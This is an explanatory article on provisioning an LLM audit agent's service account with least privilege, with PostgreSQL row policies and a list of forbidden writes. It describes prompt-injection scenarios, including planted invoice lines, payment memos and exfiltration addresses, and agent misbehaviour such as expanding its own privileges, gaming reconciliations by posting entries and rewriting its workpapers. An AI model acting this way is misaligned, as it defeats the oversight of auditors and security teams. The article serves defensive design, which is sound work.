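# Least-privilege provisioning for LLM agent service accounts, worked through for a quarterly financial audit agent

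## The audit agent, its account and its quarterly work

Least-privilege provisioning means giving a computer account only the permissions its work requires. Companies have long tried to do this for employees and ordinary programs, with mixed success, and now have to do it for LLM agents. An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that chooses and carries out steps by calling tools such as database queries or file writes. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe this as a loop. A person states a task in ordinary language, the model picks a tool, the result comes back as text, and the model picks the next tool.

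An agent logs in to a company's systems through a service account, which is an identity for software rather than a person. The security team sets the account's permissions, which limit what the agent can read, change or leak, and therefore how much damage it can do. These permissions are hard to set for an agent that audits quarterly accounts, because it must see a great deal but should be able to change almost nothing.

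### How a tool call becomes an operation

A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on a stated set of resources. Reading the table of supplier invoices and writing to it require separate permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder make the same distinction in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A role is a named bundle of permissions, such as "finance reader", that an administrator assigns as a unit. The grant is the whole set of permissions that an account holds, through roles or otherwise.

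The account also needs an access token, a digital credential that a company's login service issues to software, which then presents it with each request. Many tokens follow OAuth, an authorization standard. OAuth is also the primary way of authorizing agents under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An OAuth token can carry scopes, which are labels that specify which operations of a service the token allows.

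Suppose an agent is looking for journal entries (individual recorded changes to the accounts) above $100,000 that staff posted in the last three days of a quarter. The model produces a short piece of structured text that names a query tool and gives the conditions. This text has no effect until ordinary software around the model attaches the service account's token and sends a request to the database. The database, or a gateway in front of it, checks that the token is genuine and has not expired, that its scopes cover queries, and that the account has read permission on that table. If every check passes, the database runs the query and returns the rows; otherwise, it returns an error. The software passes the result back to the model as text, and the model generates the next step.

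All of those checks happen outside the model. An instruction such as "do not open payroll records" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any task, is only more text for the model, which may not follow it. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports that specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organization, advise enforcing the limits in the company's existing access system and filtering data before it reaches the model. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that even if a gatekeeper that works by probability refuses correctly 99 times in 100, an attacker can search for the case it gets wrong.

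The account should belong to the agent alone. People commonly give agents their own passwords and keys because it is quick. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, criticizes this habit because nobody can later establish who did what. This matters especially for an audit agent, because part of its job is to check whether the company can trace each entry to the person who made it. A log that doesn't distinguish the agent from the employee who launched it fails the same check.

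### Least privilege, prompt injection and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information, on a page that *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reproduces for a university security course. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They add that with fewer privileged programs, there are fewer unexpected interactions between them and fewer programs to examine when somebody suspects misuse.

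Two of the other principles apply directly to service accounts. Under fail-safe defaults, an account starts with no access and gains it only when someone can justify it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because if an administrator forgets to allow something, the program stops and somebody complains, whereas an administrator who forgets to forbid something may never hear about it. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object, and its designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by reusing an earlier approval.

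Over-privilege means having permissions beyond what the task needs. It matters more because an agent may not always do what its owner wants. One reason is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in its source material and follows it as if it were an instruction. For example, a supplier could add a line of small type to an invoice telling any automated reader to treat the supplier's account as already tested. The model would receive that line in the same stream of text as its real instructions and could not reliably tell them apart.

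A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights manages to misuse. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that could write files in its own directory, so that it could record usage statistics there. A user asked it to send debugging output to a file in the same directory. That file held the company's billing records, and the compiler overwrote them.

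Hardy's diagnosis is that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when an administrator later gave the compiler the extra right to write in that directory. From then on the compiler had two sources of authority, its own licence and the user's request, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. An audit agent is in much the same position when it opens a supplier's invoice. The supplier cannot access the company's ledger, but the invoice gives the supplier a channel to the agent, which can.

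Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe a financial version in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance of May 2026. In their hypothetical scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to modify contracts and approve payments, without needing their own access to the payment system. The logs look normal because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's name.

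### Why a script is easier to provision

A scheduled script that reconciles a bank account every night runs the same queries in the same order. An engineer can read the code, list the tables it uses and grant access to only those. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that this method fails for agents because they have no fixed program to read. An agent receives a request in ordinary language, and the model in effect writes a new program each time it works on one.

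Their example is a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers manage their code, to say that the work is finished. Once the task is known, the right permissions are easy to list. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right permissions change. Clearing the agent's working context before deriving a new policy is safe, but it discards everything the agent has learned so far. If the context is kept, text that an outsider may have written can influence the new policy.

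An agent may also respond to a denied request by trying another route, whereas a script normally stops or at most repeats the request. NIST's August post warns that agents can "unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths" towards a goal, and every other permission on the account is a possible path.

The second difficulty, that text can steer the agent, has no clean fix because the company often wants the agent to act on what it reads. An audit agent might read in a sales contract that a side letter sets the rebate terms, and then open the side letter. That is good auditing, but it works in much the same way as obeying the small type on the invoice. In both cases the agent changed its plan because of something it read. Christodorescu and colleagues say the distinction depends on where the triggering text came from and how far it changed the task, but agents have little reliable information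 about where text came from.

An audit agent's requests are easier to predict than a general office assistant's, because it does broadly the same work every quarter and a written audit plan describes that work. A security team can therefore predict most of the requests, but not all of them. It would be easy to hide things from an auditor that always looked in the same places, and one reason to use an agent for this work is that it can have some freedom to trace an unusual figure through whatever records are relevant.

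### The example: a manufacturer's quarterly audit

The company is an invented listed manufacturer with an internal audit department, and its calendar and counts are illustrative. Its accounting system holds the general ledger, the master record of its accounts, and the subledgers, the detailed records (such as payables and receivables) that feed the general ledger. Software copies both into a data warehouse, a separate database for analysis, so that heavy queries do not slow down the accounting system. A feed brings in bank statements. A document store holds invoices, contracts and similar paperwork, and a workpaper folder holds the workpapers, which record what an audit tested, on what evidence, and with what result.

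The agent starts once the accountants have closed the quarter, meaning they have finished posting its entries. Its working period, called the audit run, takes up 15 days of each 91-day quarter, and the agent is idle for the other 76.

On days 1 and 2, the agent plans the audit. It compares the quarter with earlier ones, looks at what previous audits found and proposes which accounts and entries to test. On days 3 to 12, it does the testing. It traces selected journal entries back to the documents that should support them and repeats reconciliations, which check that two records agree, such as the cash balance in the ledger and the bank statement balance. On days 13 to 15, it drafts a report. The head of internal audit, a human, reviews the draft, challenges or discards findings, and decides what goes forward. The agent posts no entries, makes no payments and does not issue the report.

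The agent's quarterly work is internal audit, which is separate from the interim review required by US securities rules. Those rules require a listed company to have an independent outside accountant review its financial statements for each of the first three quarters before it files them. The full annual audit covers the fourth quarter. Under AS 4105, the American auditing standard for these reviews, the accountant mostly questions management and analyses the figures for anything implausible, and gives no opinion on whether the statements are fairly presented. Internal auditors work for the company, choose their own scope, and report to management and the board. They often test individual transactions in more detail than an interim review would. The agent's report therefore doesn't replace any of the work the outside accountant has to do, but the accountant may ask to see the report and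 its workpapers, so both need to withstand an outsider's scrutiny.

### What official guidance covers so far

In December 2026, the United States had no finished official guidance for setting up this account. In their February concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked the public about the central problem, how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session by co-author Galluzzo (2026). In late October the project published ten design tenets. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they call for each agent to have its own accountable identity with minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for organizations to apply the tenets according to the risk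 of what the agent does. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten.

A practice guide with example builds is due to follow, but in mid-November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments. (NCCoE is NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. "SI" stands for super intelligence, which a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to write in place of "AI".) The concept paper's candidate use cases are office productivity, security operations and software development. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that the center outlined a demonstration in September, also set in software development. An audit department will have to adapt these examples to its own work.

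NIST's other relevant project adapts its large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to AI through overlays, which are selections from the catalogue tailored to one kind of system. The project has been called COSIS since 20 October 2026. An overlay for single agents would fit the audit case closely, but it has not been published. In early December the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed it as a proposed use case, and the only overlay text available was an annotated outline for predictive AI, from January. NIST and two other US agencies gave more direct guidance on 16 October, when they published incident-readiness practices that include least-privilege access. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that these mainly address organizations that train or evaluate agents, though companies that deploy agents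 can also use them.

The six agencies are much more definite. They say that organizations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and that nobody should give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. A financial audit agent fits this advice poorly because the records it audits are sensitive. Between the close of a quarter and the announcement of results, a listed company's ledger contains information that could move its share price, and its payables records contain suppliers' bank details.

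There is a good case for accepting the agencies' advice. Help Net Security's report lists three capabilities that are dangerous together in one agent: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The audit agent's job requires the first two, since it reads confidential ledgers and documents written by outsiders. The agencies also warn about relying on language models in critical roles that require consistent accuracy. Human review only partly addresses this concern, because a reviewer sees the findings the agent reported but will find it much harder to spot one it missed. The agencies also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive tasks before using an agent, which has some force here because a script can match a bank statement to a cash account.

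One reason to go ahead is that risk depends on what an agent can do as well as what it can see. The procurement agent in the agencies' scenario could approve payments, but an agent that can only read the books and write drafts cannot, no matter who steers it. If it also has no way to send anything outside the company, it lacks one of the three dangerous capabilities. NIST's August post is more permissive than the agencies' document. It advises enterprises to scope an agent's authorizations to "business value and risk tolerance", which leaves room for sensitive work. The agencies' document also contains pages of advice on human approval for high-impact actions and on phased deployment, some of which would be hard to explain if the agencies expected every reader to stay with harmless tasks.

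On a plain reading, the audit agent fails the "non-sensitive" half of the advice whatever permissions it has, because its job is to read the company's financial records. Whether it can meet the "low-risk" half depends almost entirely on how narrow its permissions are. A manufacturer that deploys it anyway is departing from what six national agencies recommend, and should record that in its risk register with the name of the person who accepted the risk.

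## What the agent needs to read

The security team can work out the agent's read permissions from the audit plan. For each test, the team lists the data the test uses and the narrowest permission that supplies it. The team grants no permission that isn't tied to a test. Microsoft, in a July 2026 article on agent permissions, describes a more common approach, in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because it is quick and the work looks read-only. At the manufacturer, such a role might well cover personnel files, legal correspondence and product designs, which the quarterly tests do not use.

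Professional standards are a good source of tests. *AS 2401* is the fraud standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It binds only outside auditors, but they may ask for the agent's workpapers, so it is a sensible benchmark. Under this standard, auditors select journal entries from the general ledger and examine the support for them. The standard also lists common features of improper entries: round numbers, seldom-used accounts, entry by someone who does not usually make entries, and little or no explanation for entries made at or after the end of the period.

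Each of these features corresponds to a column, such as the amount, the account code or the description. Two of them also require history, because a single quarter can't show that an account is seldom used or that a person rarely posts. Either a year of old journal lines or a small table of counts would supply that history. The table would list how many entries each person posted, and each account received, in each of the previous four quarters, which is enough for the test and reveals far less than the journal lines.

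### The six reads

The same method, applied to the whole audit plan, gives six reads. The periods are illustrative.

| Read | Tests that use it | Rows the agent can see | What the permission leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial balance (every account's balance at a given date) and chart of accounts (the list of account codes) | Comparing the quarter with earlier ones; checking that journal lines add up to the balances | Balances at the last five quarter-ends; the whole chart | Nothing |
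| Journal lines (the debits and credits that make up each entry) | Finding unusual entries | Every line for the quarter, including late adjustments; counts per account for the four earlier quarters | Descriptions on payroll lines |
| Payables and receivables subledgers | Agreeing each subledger with the general ledger; looking for duplicate invoices | Items posted in the quarter or still unpaid at its end | Bank and contact details |
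| Bank statement feed | Reconciling cash | The company's own accounts, for the quarter and the ten days after it | Other parties' account numbers |
| Posting and approval log | Checking that an authorized second person approved each entry | Entries for the quarter; counts per person for the four earlier quarters | Names (the log shows staff numbers) and login details |
| Source documents | Tracing selected entries to their support | Documents for sampled items only | All other documents |

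None of the six involves the live accounting system. The agent queries the copy in the data warehouse, so a mistake in its permissions there cannot change the company's books.

The period limits are easy to get wrong. If the agent can read only the supplier invoices posted in the quarter, the payables test won't work, because an invoice that staff posted in June and had not paid by the end of September is part of the September balance. Without that invoice, the subledger would add up to less than its control account, the general ledger account that carries its total. The PCAOB gives an unreconciled subledger as an example of a condition that may suggest fraud, so the agent could report a warning sign that its own permissions had created. The bank feed runs ten days past the quarter because payments that the company records in the last days of September may not reach the bank until October.

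Withholding a column can also stop the agent from running a test that depends on it. Auditors often compare suppliers' bank accounts with employees' accounts, because an employee who invents a supplier may have the payments sent to their own account. The warehouse can match the account numbers and give the agent a yes-or-no column without showing it the numbers. The same approach works for staff numbers in the approval log, where the agent only needs to know whether the same person posted and approved an entry.

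Restricting the document store reduces the agent's read access the most. Suppose the quarter has 40,000 journal entries and the agent selects 150 of them. A small release program takes the 150 entry numbers, finds the attached invoices and contracts, and copies them into a folder, which is the only part of the store the agent can open. If a contract mentions a side letter, the agent requests it by reference and the program logs the request. The agent can still select any entry, but it cannot read the whole store in bulk. The accounting department should not see the list of selected entries until testing ends, because managers committing fraud could use it to choose which documents to alter. The PCAOB notes that such managers might alter shipping documents.

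### A view, a row rule and a grant in SQL

Database administrators set most of these limits in SQL, the standard language for databases. The example below covers the journal lines and is written for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. It uses a view, a stored query that can be read like a table. `audit_agent` is the agent's service account. `audit_view_owner` exists only to own the view, and nobody logs in with it.

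```sql
ALTER TABLE journal_lines ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY audit_quarter ON journal_lines
    FOR SELECT TO audit_view_owner
    USING (fiscal_quarter = '2026-Q3');

GRANT SELECT ON journal_lines TO audit_view_owner;

CREATE VIEW audit_journal_lines AS
    SELECT entry_id, line_no, fiscal_quarter, posting_date,
           account_code, amount,
           length(description) AS description_length,
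           CASE WHEN NOT payroll THEN description END AS description
    FROM journal_lines;

ALTER VIEW audit_journal_lines OWNER TO audit_view_owner;

GRANT SELECT ON audit_journal_lines TO audit_agent;
```

The first statement turns on row filtering for the table. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, ordinary queries can then access only the rows that a policy allows, and a table without any policy shows no rows. The finance analysts will therefore find the table empty until an administrator writes a policy for them too. That policy should name the analysts' accounts. PostgreSQL combines policies with OR by default, so a policy that lets all users see all rows would also remove the agent's quarterly limit.

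The `CREATE POLICY` statement limits reads (`SELECT` in SQL) to rows for which the condition after `USING` is true. The condition tests the quarter the accountants assigned the entry to rather than the date they posted it. An entry posted in October but assigned to the third quarter therefore stays visible, which matters because late entries are among those most worth testing. The `GRANT` that follows lets the view's owner read the table.

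The agent can read only the columns listed in the view. PostgreSQL's *CREATE VIEW* explains that columns added to a table later do not become part of an existing view, even one defined with `SELECT *`. The `CASE` line follows an example in PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges*, in which an office assistant can see everyone in a phone list but not the numbers marked private. Here the agent can see the amounts and account codes of payroll lines, but their descriptions come back blank because they may name employees. A description is also hidden if the line's payroll marker has not been filled in. A missing explanation is one sign of an improper entry, so the view also gives the length of each description to let the agent tell a hidden one from an empty one.

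The change of owner is the step administrators are most likely to miss. When someone queries a view, PostgreSQL normally applies the view owner's permissions and row policies to the underlying table, so a policy written for `audit_agent` would have no effect here. If the table's owner also owned the view, the agent would see every quarter, because table owners normally bypass row policies. The `security_invoker` setting makes the database apply the agent's own policies instead, but the agent then needs permission on the underlying table too.

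The last line gives the agent only `SELECT` on the view. `GRANT ALL` would be a mistake because a simple view like this one can pass changes through to the underlying table, although the owner's lack of write permission would still block them here. PostgreSQL's *GRANT* states that an account's privileges are the sum of those granted to it directly, those it gets from its roles and those granted to all users, so the administrator has to check for older, wider grants before relying on this one. According to the same page, revoking access to one column after granting access to the whole table has no effect.

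Putting the quarter condition inside the view and skipping the policy would be simpler, but according to PostgreSQL's documentation, this does not reliably hide rows unless the view has the `security_barrier` setting. Without it, the database may run a function from the user's query before applying the filter, and the function can reveal the hidden rows, for instance in an error message. A fixed monthly report would never contain such a query, but an agent writes its own queries, and text planted in a document could lead it to write one.

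Even with that setting, a determined user can learn something about hidden rows from how long queries take. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, granting any access to the data is probably unwise if this is a concern. The manufacturer can follow that advice for the most sensitive payroll details by leaving them out of the warehouse tables that supply the agent's views.

Other warehouses have their own versions of the row rule. For BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, Google Cloud's *Introduction to BigQuery row-level security* shows a single statement that names the users and the condition for which rows they can read. Google Cloud's *Using row-level security with other BigQuery features* explains that some operations, such as changing data, require a filter set to TRUE, which gives an account access to every row. An engineer might add that filter to the agent's account to fix a failing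 job, which would remove the quarterly limit.

### Complete populations and free access

Restricting what the agent can read can weaken the audit. A sample supports a conclusion about the quarter only if the agent drew it from all of the quarter's entries. In *Audit Focus*, a publication for auditors of smaller listed companies, PCAOB staff remind auditors to test whether the list of journal entries is accurate and complete, including any list they import into audit software. Inspectors commonly find that auditors have not tested completeness. The agent's filtered view is such a list, and the security team has deliberately removed data from it.

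Row limits are more dangerous than column limits because they can hide data without causing an error. If the agent queries a column it isn't allowed to read, it gets an error, which is logged. If a policy hides 2,000 of the 40,000 entries, the query succeeds and returns 38,000. The agent could then report that it found nothing unusual, and neither it nor the head of internal audit would have any sign that entries were missing. The security team should therefore give the agent every journal line for the quarter, mask the sensitive fields, and use the row filter only to exclude entries from other quarters.

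The agent can check most of this by arithmetic. For each account, the opening balance plus the quarter's journal lines should equal the closing balance:

closing balance = opening balance + debits − credits

This form suits accounts such as cash, where debits increase the balance. The signs are reversed for liabilities. Suppose accrued expenses, a liability account, opened at $4.0 million and closed at $4.9 million, but the lines the agent can see add only $0.6 million. Then $0.3 million of entries are missing, and the agent should stop and report the gap before it samples anything.

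An entry and its reversal could both be missing without changing any balance, so the agent should also look for gaps in the entry numbers. The balances come from the same warehouse as the lines, so one copying error could affect both. A human auditor can guard against this by taking the entry count and closing balances directly from the accounting system.

If the accounting system runs on PostgreSQL, the program that fills the warehouse should set `row_security` to off. PostgreSQL then raises an error if a row policy would remove anything from a query's result, but it does not bypass the policy. The manual recommends this setting for backups, where silently losing rows could be disastrous, and the same reason applies to filling the warehouse.

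Some adjustments never pass through the general ledger. Accountants may make them in a spreadsheet or in the software that combines subsidiaries' accounts, and the PCAOB asks auditors to test them as well as formal entries. The balance check cannot find them because the ledger is consistent without them. The agent's read access to the journal therefore has to include a list of these adjustments, and the agent has to compare the closing balances with the draft financial statements to see whether the list explains every difference.

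A harder objection is that the profession's own rules call for broad access. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) took effect in January 2025, according to Grant Thornton's *New Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). They describe internal audit's authority as allowing "free and unrestricted access" to activities across the organization, including its records. Under the standards, the board should work with senior management to make that possible. An auditor who sees only what someone else has selected is in a weak position, especially if that person works in the department under audit.

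The same standards also support limiting access. They require internal auditors to manage the risk of disclosing information inadvertently, and the IIA advises revoking auditors' digital permissions once they no longer need the data. It also advises the head of internal audit to check periodically what access the auditors need. On this reading, the department has unrestricted access, and each person or tool in it gets what the current work requires. If the agent has reason to check a record outside its six reads, a human auditor can open it. This takes some time, but the department keeps its full access.

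Limiting what the agent can read works only if internal audit controls the limits. In PostgreSQL, only a table's owner can change its row policies, and at many companies the owner will be someone in finance or IT. The head of internal audit should therefore approve the text of every view and policy and keep a copy with the workpapers. A human auditor should compare that copy with the database before each audit run. Otherwise a manager could keep records out of the audit by requesting a small change to a filter.

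### What reading can expose

Read permissions can cause harm even though they change nothing. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, count a read as an action that needs authorization, just as a write does. One of their reasons is that a data source may need protection and also contain hostile instructions. Their example is an email inbox, which holds private messages but also accepts text from anyone who knows the address.

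Several of the sources the agent reads contain text written by outsiders. Suppliers write the invoices and much of the text in the payables subledger. The bank feed is a less obvious source, but anyone who pays the company can usually attach a short message to the payment, so a stranger could put a prompt injection in front of the agent by transferring one cent. Amounts, dates and account codes leave almost no room for an injection. A cautious team could therefore remove free-text columns from the views that cover the whole quarter and supply them only for sampled items. The agent could then no longer search all descriptions for phrases such as "per CFO", but an ordinary search program could do this and return the matching entry numbers.

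Harmless facts can also reveal a sensitive one when combined. If a department has one employee, its payroll line shows that person's salary even with the name removed. The IIA uses individual salaries as an example of confidential information. The view could merge the payroll lines of small departments, which would keep the totals correct, but a human auditor would then have to test the separate lines. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named limits on combined data as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

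The agent's report can also expose data. The agent reads under its own account, but the people who read its report have different and often narrower permissions. The Hacker News published an example from Wing Security, which sells tools for this problem. A new employee with deliberately limited access asks a marketing agent why customers are leaving, and the agent answers with details about particular customers that the employee couldn't have opened. The agent has permission to read every record it uses, and nobody has misconfigured anything.

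At the manufacturer, the head of internal audit is allowed to see nearly everything, but a later version of the report may go to the manager of a plant that the audit criticizes. If a finding quotes a supplier's contract to show that the plant overpaid, the manager learns the prices that other plants negotiated. The database cannot prevent this, because the agent was allowed to read the contract and the contract's access restrictions don't apply to text quoted in the report.

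The head of internal audit should therefore settle the list of readers before the agent starts drafting. Findings can then refer to evidence by record number instead of quoting it. A reader who wants to see the contract has to open it in the document store, which checks that reader's own permissions. The workpapers contain the full evidence, so their list of readers should be shorter than the report's.

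## What the agent needs to write, and what it must not

The audit plan requires a record of the tests, questions to the accounting department, and a draft report. Each needs one write permission, which lets the agent add new records but not change or remove existing ones, including those it wrote.

### The three writes

The agent saves workpapers in its own folder, where it can create files but cannot edit or delete them. If it finds a mistake in a bank reconciliation, it saves a corrected version under a new name. The IIA's standards require workpapers that would let another competent person repeat the work and get the same results, which is difficult if the agent has overwritten the record of some steps.

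Permission to edit files, which is broader than permission to create them, would let the agent rewrite its own evidence. Suppose that on day 5 the agent records that a $180,000 invoice has no delivery note. On day 9 it opens another document from the same supplier, containing a planted instruction to mark all of that supplier's items as cleared. If the agent could edit files, it could change the day 5 workpaper, and the head of internal audit would see only a clean test. If it can only create files, it may still write a false second workpaper, but that will contradict the first, and a reviewer can notice.

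The agent also saves its list of sampled entries in this folder, where the release program reads it. The agent can add entries in a new file, but it can't replace the original list after reading the documents, so it can't swap an awkward entry for a harmless one.

Some items will fail a test for an innocent reason that only the accountants know. The agent asks about failed items by opening a ticket in the accounting department's queue. It can create tickets and comment on the ones it created. The queue accepts only recipients on a list of named accounting staff that the head of internal audit has approved.

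If the agent could write to any recipient, an attacker could plant a line in an invoice telling it to "confirm the outstanding balance" with an address the attacker controls. Ticket systems often email a copy to everyone who follows a ticket, so the agent must not be able to add followers either.

Even a question to the right department reveals which entry the agent is testing. The agent should therefore ask only after the release program has copied that entry's documents, so that nobody can alter them first. The ticket software has to ensure that the question goes to someone other than the person who posted the entry, because the agent sees staff numbers and not names. The IIA's standards treat information as more reliable when it comes from an independent source or when other evidence supports it, so the agent should not clear an exception because of a reply alone.

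The agent submits the finished report to a queue that the head of internal audit reviews. Permission to publish would let a draft reach plant managers or the board before anyone had checked it, and a later correction would not undo an unfounded accusation of fraud. The IIA's standards require the head of internal audit (the chief audit executive) both to approve the final report before the department issues it and to distribute it, so an agent that published its own report would be taking over both duties.

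The agent should not be able to change the report after submitting it, or the head of internal audit could approve one text and issue another. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) suggests cryptographic checksums for this problem. A checksum is a short value computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the checksum. The queue can compute one when the head of internal audit approves the report and check just before release that the report still matches it.

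### Writes that stay forbidden

| Forbidden write | Reason |
|---|---|
| Posting, amending or reversing journal entries | The agent would be changing the records it audits. |
| Changing supplier or bank details | The next payment would go to the wrong account and would otherwise look normal. |
| Releasing payments | The company may never recover the money, and no audit test involves making a payment. |
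| Altering logs | The posting log is evidence for the approval test, and other logs show what the agent did. |
| Changing permissions, including its own | The agent could give itself any other write in this table. |
| Sending mail outside the company | Anyone who steered the agent could use it to send out confidential records. |

This list is useful when somebody later asks to give the agent one of these write permissions, because a request is easier to refuse when the reason is already written down. Such requests are likely to come up, since Microsoft describes how an agent's work often expands to include "fixing issues it finds". The list isn't strictly necessary, because the account starts with no access and no audit test needs any of these writes.

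The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies illustrates the risk to logs with a company that gives its software-update agent broad write access to the file system. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

The agencies recommend running agents in isolated environments with no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a human has approved it. At the manufacturer, the database, document store and ticket system should each record what the agent does, and the agent should have no part in writing those records. NIST's catalogue adds that an organization should store logs on a separate system, so that an attacker who takes over the system being logged does not also control the logs. (The catalogue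 calls this "audit information", but it means system logs and similar records, not financial workpapers.)

The six agencies advise organizations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. They also want a recorded chain and an expiry time whenever an agent delegates access, because an agent that can't expand its own privileges might start a helper agent and pass it a token. The audit agent doesn't need to delegate, so the security team can forbid delegation entirely.

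The agencies also advise organizations to separate duties by defining agent roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". They don't define these roles, but presumably the first plans the work, the second gathers information and the third makes changes. Microsoft similarly recommends different roles or tools for reading and writing when a workflow both gathers evidence and fixes problems.

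The manufacturer can follow this advice completely for the ledger, because the audit agent only reads it and accountants make any changes. How the advice applies to the three permitted writes is less clear. A strict team would move them to a small ordinary program that has its own account and checks each recipient and file name before acting. An agent that had just read a hostile invoice would then lack the credentials to send tickets, but the team would have another program and another account to maintain. With writes this narrow, a single account is defensible as long as the storage service and both queues enforce the limits themselves.

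### Where separation of duties comes from

Separation of duties means that no one person or account both performs a transaction and approves or checks it. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (*15 USC 7262*), the 2002 law on corporate accounting, does not mention this rule, though people often attribute it to that section. The section requires a company's annual report to state that management is responsible for internal control over financial reporting, and to assess how well those controls work. The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management’s Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* describes a top-down, risk-based assessment, so management has some discretion over which controls to rely on.

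Separation of duties comes from the framework a company uses for this assessment. Most companies use one from COSO, a joint initiative of several accounting and auditing bodies. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), companies using the framework typically build separation into their controls, and management chooses alternative controls where separation isn't practical. A company that let an audit agent post entries would therefore not automatically be breaking the law. It would have to explain what protects the ledger instead, and most large listed companies would also have to satisfy an outside auditor.

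The guide gives two reasons for separating duties. Two people are less likely to collude than one is to misbehave alone, and they are less likely to make the same mistake. Neither reason applies well to two agents that run on the same model. The same planted text could steer both, and if one misreads a rebate clause, the other may well misread it too. The six agencies suggest approval by multiple agents for moderate-stakes actions, but for high-stakes actions they also want human approval. A listed company's ledger entries are arguably high-stakes because they feed its published accounts.

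Control AC-5 in NIST's catalogue requires an organization to document which duties need separating, then set access permissions to match. Those who administer access should not also administer the logs. The catalogue also warns that violations can span several systems. For example, if the ticket system automatically posts a proposed correction when someone closes the ticket, an agent that can close tickets can post entries even without posting permission in the accounting system. The security team therefore has to check what each ticket action triggers, as well as the permissions in the accounting system.

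The IIA's standards warn of self-review bias, in which people overlook mistakes in their own work. They presume that an auditor's objectivity is impaired if the auditor gives assurance on an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. They also require the audit department to be independent of the managers it audits. The standards were written for people, but the reasons behind them apply at least as strongly to an agent, since it may run the same model with the same weaknesses every quarter.

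### How correcting the ledger becomes self-review

Suppose the agent finds a supplier invoice for $45,000 that someone recorded as $54,000. It has posting permission, so on day 8 it enters a $9,000 correction. The balance is now right, but the ledger contains an entry that the agent itself made.

That entry came after the end of the quarter and from an account that seldom posts. Both are common features of improper entries, so a sound test should select it. If the agent skips its own entries, it has not tested the complete population, but if it tests them, it is judging its own work. It would probably rely on the same reading of the invoice that led to the correction, so a mistaken correction could easily pass.

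If the agent counts as an auditor responsible for the activity, the 12-month presumption covers the next three quarterly audits and about half of the fourth, because four 91-day quarters come to 364 days. Another correction in any of those audits would restart the period. One correction may not amount to responsibility for an activity, but correcting records every quarter looks much more like it.

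Human review would not fully solve this, because the agent works for the head of internal audit. If the agent keeps part of the ledger, even just to automate a few corrections, the head is arguably responsible for that work too. Under the IIA's standards, someone independent from outside the department must then oversee audits of that work.

An agent that can post entries can also pass a test by changing the books. If the cash account doesn't reconcile, the agent could post an entry for the difference instead of looking for the missing item, and that entry may hide a theft. The six agencies call this kind of shortcut specification gaming, and give the example of an agent that maximizes uptime by disabling security updates.

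### The case for small fixes

There is a reasonable case for letting the agent correct minor errors. If a clerk has charged $40 of freight to the wrong account, writing and answering a ticket may cost more than the error. Accountants are busy after a quarter closes, so small mistakes may sit in a queue for weeks.

The accounting profession also accepts that AI may post entries in some circumstances. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) groups uses into eight types and sets minimum control expectations. One type is posting, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *COSO creates audit-ready guidance for governing generative AI*. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* summarizes COSO's advice that companies should match the level of human review, approval and separation of duties to the risk of each use,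 which is very low for a $40 freight charge.

However, that argument supports posting by an agent in the accounting department, whose work somebody else then audits, but not by the auditor. A size limit wouldn't solve the problem either, because an agent could split a large correction into small ones, and many small errors of one kind may point to a broken control that the audit should report.

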